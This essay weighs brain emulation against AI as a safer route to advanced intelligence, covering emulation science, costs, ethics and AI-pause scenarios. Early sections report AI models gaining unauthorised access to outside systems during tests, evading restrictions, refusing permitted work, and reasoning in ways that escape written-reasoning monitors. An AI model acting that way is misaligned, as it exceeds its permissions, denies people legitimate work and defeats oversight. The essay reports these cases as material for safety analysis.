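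Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, after a contractor mistakenly connected a supposedly closed simulation to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Developers have sometimes held models back. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Anthropic moved training of its next model from November to January, though it said no incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). OpenAI's decision shows that alignment tests can find faults serious enough to stop a release, but we can learn little from it about faults the tests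 miss.

### Inspecting a machine and knowing a person

AI systems are much easier than people to study on a large scale. After the break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. An earlier search of about 141,000 records was too small and missed one of the four. Nobody has a comparable record of any person's behavior. Developers can also retrain a faulty model and test it again, and they have years of practice at this.

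An emulation would be software too, so supervisors could record every simulated neuron. But Linssen and Koene point out that scientists cannot yet generally interpret patterns of neural firing. An AI system often writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, which gives supervisors a more direct, though imperfect, view.

Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to monitor them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, used to aim mainly to understand fully how they work. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately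 or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity directly. Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change by late 2025. Researchers still cannot reliably read a model's aims from its internal numbers.

The case for emulations therefore rests on familiarity. People have long experience of how fear, pride, loyalty and ambition affect human behaviour, and a candidate's friends, colleagues and rivals have seen how that person behaves over decades. AI systems acquire their aims in training, and the results can be odd. According to ITmedia, Mythos 5 sometimes refused permitted work that it judged unethical, and at other times evaded restrictions to finish a task. Anthropic thinks that judgements that vary with the situation in this way make a model's actions harder to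 predict.

Our familiarity with people helps most when an emulation stays close to human life. If a project ran a few accurate, unmodified copies at about human speed, the original people's records would be good evidence of how the copies would behave, and the copies would probably be safer than AI systems of equal ability. If it ran millions of altered copies at high speed, those records would be weak evidence, and the project would have much less experience correcting the copies than AI companies have correcting models.

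The comparison has to be between an emulated person and an AI system of equal ability. METR's reviewers accepted that the risk was low mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage. A single emulated researcher could not do much damage either, so its harmlessness would not show that its values were safe.

### The moral cost

Even the safest use of emulation would harm people if the copies were conscious. The likely scanning methods destroy the brain, and Catherine Liang, another researcher in the collection from the McGovern Institute, regards uploading as a catastrophic risk if it merely copies someone's consciousness while the original dies. Shulman's method of improving emulations would create and delete many damaged minds.

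Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that making such a being safe would tend to wrong it. They imagine a company in 2080 that builds an emulation called Emma by blending scans of thousands of volunteers. Because Emma is a blend, she is not a copy of any one person and has no earlier life that could serve as evidence of her character. Engineers make her believe that she has escaped, watch what she does, erase her memory, adjust her mind and try again. They induce stress or fear when she has unwanted thoughts. They reset her to the state in which she works best. For office tasks, she works best when she believes she has just returned from a holiday. By the time of her limited release, this stage of testing has lasted just under two calendar years, or about ten million years of her experience.

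Bradley and Saad identify ten ways an emulated person might be wronged: she might be created, destroyed, made to suffer, deceived, brainwashed, surveilled, exploited, confined, stunted or excluded from politics. Several of these are also the safety measures that would justify trusting her. Testers deceive her because she might behave well only when she knows they are watching, and they confine her because she might be dangerous.

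The company might reply that it could give Emma enough pleasure to make her life good overall. Bradley and Saad answer that benefiting someone does not cancel a wrong done to them, and that pleasure for later copies does not help the earlier ones the company deleted. The company might also claim self-defence, but it chose to create the danger.

Unlike Emma, a particular volunteer could agree to confinement and testing before the scan. That consent would carry some moral weight, as it does when a soldier enlists. But the volunteer would be consenting for copies who might later want to withdraw, and testers who rely on deception could not tell a copy when its tests had ended.

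Bradley and Saad extend the argument to advanced AI systems that descend from today's models, if those systems merit moral consideration. Whether they do is harder to judge than for an accurate copy of a human brain, so a project that uses emulations to avoid the risks of AI would be more likely than an AI company to wrong the minds it tests. But AI companies could run far more instances, and so might do more harm in total if their systems can suffer.

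A recent paper from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, proposes designing AI systems so that nobody has grounds to claim they deserve rights. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #197*, objects that removing the traits that support such claims would damage the systems' abilities and alignment and turn them against their makers. He would prefer not to build such systems. Bradley and Saad would delay building any being that merits moral consideration, whether emulation or AI, until developers have resolved these ethical problems.

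## Whether emulation could arrive in time and at a usable cost

Brain emulation could reduce the risk from AI only if it arrived while people could still change the outcome, and at a price somebody would pay. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. When they finished their review of five species in September 2025, nobody had recorded 90% of the neurons in any animal at once.

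| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Largest recording of single neurons | Best simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About ten, from different worms | About 150 neurons | 136 neurons steering a simulated body |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | Over 70,000 neurons, once a second | Single circuits and reflexes |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete | The upper third of the brain | Whole brain, with very simple neurons |
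| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | One million neurons, twice a second | Patches of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre, about a millionth of the brain | About 100 neurons, during surgery | 86 billion simple neurons with guessed wiring |

Biologists have had a map of the wiring of the worm C. elegans for forty years and still cannot emulate the worm, partly because wiring alone does not determine how signals travel. One team stimulated the worm's neurons and measured the effect across 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the map predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held for about 14 seconds. The results imply that extending this to about two minutes would take recordings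 from roughly 8,400 worms.

Max Schons, who led the 2025 review, argues in an essay for Asimov Press that critics of emulation give too much weight to the worm. A crawling worm bends too fast for any software to track its neurons, and some larger animals are easier to record. Schons thinks a convincing emulation of an animal with under a million neurons could arrive within three to eight years, given about $100 million. The most useful data so far come from a zebrafish larva. Researchers recorded its neurons for two hours and then scanned the same animal's brain, so modellers will be able to compare its wiring with its activity. That project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and its recordings are about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons.

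### What the simulated flies can do

The adult fruit fly has a complete wiring map and the most convincing simulation. Philip Shiu and colleagues published the basic model in 2024. Each simulated neuron adds up its incoming signals, which fade over time, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The map supplies the connections and their relative strengths. The modellers adjusted only one number, the effect of a single synapse, until stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons produced the right response in a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model then made 164 testable predictions, mainly about feeding and grooming, and 91% were correct.

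That is good evidence that wiring reveals a lot about what a circuit does. But the model's neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, unlike those in a living brain. The model also leaves out most of the chemical signals that change how a fly responds when it is hungry or frightened.

In March 2026, Eon connected this model to a simulated fly body, which walked, groomed itself and drank. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company released the existing brain model but not the new part that links it to the body. Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* explains that the scan covered only the brain, so Eon could not trace the real motor neurons and instead matched brain signals to movement patterns in the body model. Much of the realistic walking may therefore come from the body model.

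Press accounts made the accuracy figure sound broader than it is. Cuarto Poder describes 91% accuracy in reproducing behaviour, and Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gives 95% for predicting movement. The 91% in the 2025 review applies to the 164 predictions, so it does not measure how closely a simulated fly's overall behaviour matches a real fly's. Shiu, who co-wrote that review, also works for Eon and owns shares in it.

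A newer map, which covers a male fly's brain and nerve cord, prompted many amateurs to post videos in 2026 of fly brains playing video games, driving robots and trading cryptocurrency. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations and concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of those with traceable code lacked a full loop from sensing to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had trained too heavily on one song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw.

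*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a deliberate version of the same mistake. A team at the University of Washington connected a worm's neural wiring to a fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs and the model was biologically meaningless. If a trained connection can produce lifelike behaviour from the wrong brain, such behaviour is weak evidence that a copy works as the original did. This matters more for a human emulation, because the reason to trust one is that it has the same inner workings as a person.

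### From mice to people

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200–300 million, and paying people to correct the tracing software's mistakes would cost another $7–21 billion. In a more recent essay, Schons sees a path to a full map in about five years for $100 million, but elsewhere in the essay estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. Better software accounts for much of the difference from Wellcome's estimate. A Google tool called PATHFINDER cuts human correction by a factor of about 80, which would reduce Wellcome's correction cost to $90–260 million. Nobody has finished such a map, and a US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

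Even a complete map would leave out how the neurons behave. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow individual neurons only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres, and Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record a whole mouse brain. Modellers would have to infer each neuron's behaviour from its shape and molecules. A 2021 study gives this approach some support. It found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength in one part of the mouse cortex. Nobody has shown that the method works for a whole brain.

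The size of the human brain is itself an obstacle. Experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting each neuron in the cubic millimetre mapped so far. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. A human map therefore depends on nearly complete automation.

Asimov Press published Schons's dates early in 2026. Schons calls them optimistic.

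| Brain | First emulation | Cost | How far off the estimate could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a million neurons | 3–8 years | About $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | 10 more years, 10 times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | 20–50 more years, 10 times the cost |

The human figure depends on prices falling. Schons estimates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion if the work were simply scaled up from the mouse. The dates are also for generic brains, because researchers would have to combine data from many individuals. Schons therefore expects the first human emulation to have no particular person's memories or personality. Plans that depend on copying a trusted person would have to wait longer.

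### Why learning is the hardest part to copy

Most brain simulations copy neurons' fast signals but hold the connections between neurons, called synapses, fixed. In a living brain, a synapse strengthens or weakens for a few seconds after use, lasting changes in its strength build up over minutes and hours, and neurons add and remove synapses over days and weeks.

To find the rules that govern these changes, researchers would need to watch the same synapses change over hours or days inside a working brain. The methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so they can capture each synapse only once. Scientists have formulas that match the changes in standard laboratory experiments but don't know whether those formulas hold for ordinary brain activity.

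The 2026 LessWrong memo on whether emulation will matter for the AI transition considers two ways around this. One is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate each in a chosen way, then preserve it and examine its molecules. At $30–100 per measurement, a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million $5–10 billion. The memo says it is unclear how many would be enough. The neurons also need one to three months to mature, regardless of funding.

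The alternative is to simulate the chemistry. Simulating ten seconds inside one dendritic spine, the tiny bump on a neuron where a synapse forms, took about 2,400 processor-hours. Learning takes minutes to hours and involves many more kinds of molecule, so the author estimates that each measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much by simulation as by experiment. Better AI could cut the cost of simulation much more than the cost of growing cells.

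Researchers might have to work out the brain's learning rules only once. If people differ mainly in their wiring, the same rules would work for everyone, with some adjustment for genetic differences. But a mistake in the rules would then appear in every emulation.

### The race with AI

Forecasts for AI are much earlier than these dates. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he had changed his mind, partly because AI had advanced so quickly in mathematics, and now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate Patel published later that month, the researcher Ege Erdil was more cautious, giving about a 20% chance that runaway progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for the automation of all work.

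Even Erdil's median falls before the optimistic date for a generic human emulation. For emulation to come first, AI would have to be slower than Erdil expects and emulation about as fast as Schons hopes. Suppose there is a 25% chance that full automation comes after 2050 and a 20% chance that a human emulation exists by then. If these were independent, the chance of both would be 5%. The true figure is probably lower, because emulation research increasingly relies on AI, so slow AI progress would also slow emulation.

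The memo predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. It also gives its author's impression, not based on a survey, that everyone who has thought about the matter expects AGI to come before emulation. Eon comes closest to an exception. It said in March that it planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, but it treats human emulation as a long-term goal. At its recent pace, scanning a single mouse brain would take decades.

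Emulation projects probably receive only tens of millions of dollars a year. The author accepts that emulation would be considerably closer if it were funded on the scale of AI, which receives hundreds of billions. The money would pay for microscopes and for many experiments at once, but it would do less to speed up steps that must be done in order, such as checking a mouse emulation before risking a person's brain. Investors also have little reason to fund emulation while AI seems likely to do the same work sooner.

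### About a year after AGI

AI could also help build emulations. The memo's author estimates that a human emulation would take at least about a year after AGI arrives, assuming AGI makes tracing neurons, designing experiments and writing software almost free. The remaining work is physical and mostly has to happen in order: finding the learning rules, checking them on a whole mouse, then scanning a person. The author thinks this could take six months if everything worked the first time and someone spent about $10 billion, but that more than a year is likelier.

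The estimate for the scan shows how much the schedule depends on equipment that doesn't exist yet. With the best light-microscope method, one machine could image about 1.3 cubic millimetres of brain a year in enough detail. A human brain is 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so it would need about 900,000 machine-years. Another microscope collects data 56 times as fast, but its images are too blurred for tracing neurons. If engineers could combine the speed of one with the sharpness of the other, the scan would need

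900,000 ÷ 56 ≈ 16,000 machine-years

The project would need about 190,000 microscopes to finish in a month, and manufacturers make only a few hundred comparable ones a year. It would need even more if researchers had to stain the tissue several times to see enough kinds of protein.

Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up single steps, because the work has dozens of stages that depend on one another and on the speed of chemical processes. If AI eliminated 80% of the time in a 20-year programme, the rest would still take four years. Testing is especially hard to speed up because an emulated mouse, though it might run faster than real time, has to be compared with a living mouse that can't.

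An AI able to run these laboratories would be close to AGI, so it would help emulation arrive soon after AGI but rarely before it. The delay would matter less if AGI took several years to become superintelligent.

### What an emulation would cost to run

The memo's figure of 10,000 to 40,000 chips starts from one of Zanichelli and colleagues' scenarios, in which the simulation divides each neuron into five electrical compartments. Running a human brain this way at normal speed, and updating every synapse 10,000 times a second, would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, the full output of about 209,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

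Most of those updates would be wasted, since a typical cortical neuron fires only a few times a second. If the program updated a synapse only when a signal reached it, it would do so much less arithmetic that memory would become the limit. The chips must hold the current state of about 170 trillion synapses, and each H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. To estimate how many chips are needed, the memo's author adds room for the information that learning requires, which the 2025 scenario leaves out, and divides the total by 80 gigabytes.

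| Assumption | Memory needed | H100 chips | Cost per hour at $2 a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every synapse | 3.5 million gigabytes | About 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Delete some weak synapses | 2 million gigabytes | About 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Delete most weak synapses | 1 million gigabytes | About 10,000 | $20,000 |

The central figure of $40,000 an hour therefore assumes that engineers can delete many of a person's weaker synapses without harm, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain simulation. Newer chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, which has 288 gigabytes of memory, would reduce the number of chips needed to less than a third, although each costs more to rent.

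A skilled office worker costs about $200 an hour. An emulation running at human speed would cost 200 times as much as the worker, and one running five times faster would cost 40 times as much per hour of thought. If the price of computing halves every two years, an emulation would cost the same as the worker in about 15 years at human speed, or 11 years at the higher speed. AI would also become cheaper over the same period.

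The supply of chips would also limit the number of emulations. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One per cent of them could run 50 emulations, at a cost of about $17.5 billion a year. That might be worth paying for 50 irreplaceable people, but it is far fewer than the enormous workforce Salamon and Shulman had in mind.

Specialised hardware might lower the price. Intel's Hala Point, a machine designed to work more like a brain, holds 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the number of synapses in a human brain would take about 1,300 of these machines.

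### Why thousandfold speed is out of reach

The memo's limit of about five times human speed comes from the simulation's time steps. Each step covers a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, and every chip has to finish one step before any can start the next. A step can therefore take up to 100 microseconds at human speed, 20 at five times human speed, and 10 at ten times. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds per step for the arithmetic alone. That leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals at fivefold speed, but it makes tenfold speed impossible.

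Running at a thousand times real time allows a tenth of a microsecond for each step. Finishing the arithmetic in that time would take about 110 times as many chips, or 2.2 million, at $4.4 million an hour. This assumes that the chips exchange signals instantly, but light travels only 30 metres in that time, less than the length of a large data centre.

Engineers could get around part of this. Signals between distant regions of a real brain take milliseconds to arrive, so chips that simulate different regions don't need to exchange signals at every step. That would ease the communication problem but not reduce the arithmetic. Chinese researchers ran the largest human-scale simulation so far on about 14,000 chips. It used much simpler neurons and ran 65 to 120 times slower than a real brain.

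This kind of emulation could not run fast enough for plans like Salamon's, which turn a short lead into centuries or millennia of research. Running one emulated researcher for the four-year lead in Salamon's example would also cost about $1.4 billion.

Neuron models that need less computation offer the best hope of overturning these figures. In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that matching the brain's abilities takes around 10¹⁵ operations a second. About 15 H100s can provide that, at a cost of about $30 an hour. An emulation that efficient would cost less than many employees and could run much faster than a person.

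Carlsmith's figure is an estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's abilities, and nobody knows how to compress an emulation of a particular person to run on that much. One could run a full emulation and train a small neural network to imitate it. A few seconds of behaviour might be fairly easy to capture, but capturing how someone's beliefs develop over years might require running the full emulation for years first. The smaller network would be trained to match a record of the emulation, so it would be hard to trust for the same reason as a low-fidelity emulation.

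The estimates could also be too low. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a faithful copy might need hundreds of compartments for each neuron. If the program updates synapses only when signals arrive, nearly all the remaining arithmetic is for simulating neurons. With 100 compartments per neuron instead of five, each step would take about 220 microseconds, and the emulation would run at less than half human speed on the same chips.

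### An agreed pause in AI

If emulations arrive after AGI, cost more and think only a little faster than people, they have little chance in open competition with AI. They would matter mainly under the global ban on AI development that the memo's author considers. Funding emulation now could help by shortening the wait for it.

Suppose the ban has the same small chance h of collapsing in any month, and that building an emulation takes T months. Arriving Δ months earlier makes a difference only if the ban would have collapsed during those Δ months. When Δ is small, the chance of this is about

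h × Δ × e^(−hT)

where e ≈ 2.718. The last factor is the chance that the ban survives long enough to matter. The whole expression is largest when h = 1/T, that is, when the ban lasts on average exactly as long as the building takes. The chance then equals Δ ÷ (eT). For an emulation that takes 12 months to build and arrives 0.3 months sooner,

0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

| Average length of the ban | Chance that arriving 0.3 months sooner matters |
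|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 0.9% |
| 10 years | 0.2% |

A weak ban collapses before anyone can build an emulation, and a strong one lasts until emulation arrives anyway. The author uses 0.3% because a ban would probably not last the ideal length of time.

The author estimates that $100 million would shorten the later work by 0.3 months. If AGI is ten years away, the whole field might spend $600 million by then and shorten that work by two months, and $100 million is roughly 15% of that spending. The saving is small because the slowest step, finding the learning rules, needs AI that doesn't exist yet, and such AI would quickly outdo most of the earlier research.

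A much larger head start would change the result. If early work cut the building time from 12 months to 6, and the ban had an even chance of surviving its first 6 months, the chance of making a difference could reach 25%. But the author expects even $1 billion to save only half a month, far less than the 6 months saved in this case.

The constant risk of collapse is also a simplification. Governments might agree on a fixed end date, in which case saving a few days would usually make no difference but would occasionally determine whether emulation arrived before the ban ended. They might also extend a ban if emulations were clearly close to working, so early research could help by making emulation look achievable as well as by saving time.

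A harder problem is that the 12-month schedule depends on having AI near the level of AGI work on emulation during the ban. Governments would have to stop AI development after it reached that level but before it became too dangerous, and keep using the systems they already had. If they stopped it earlier, building an emulation could take decades. If it took 20 years, even a ban that lasted 20 years on average would have only a 37% chance of lasting long enough.
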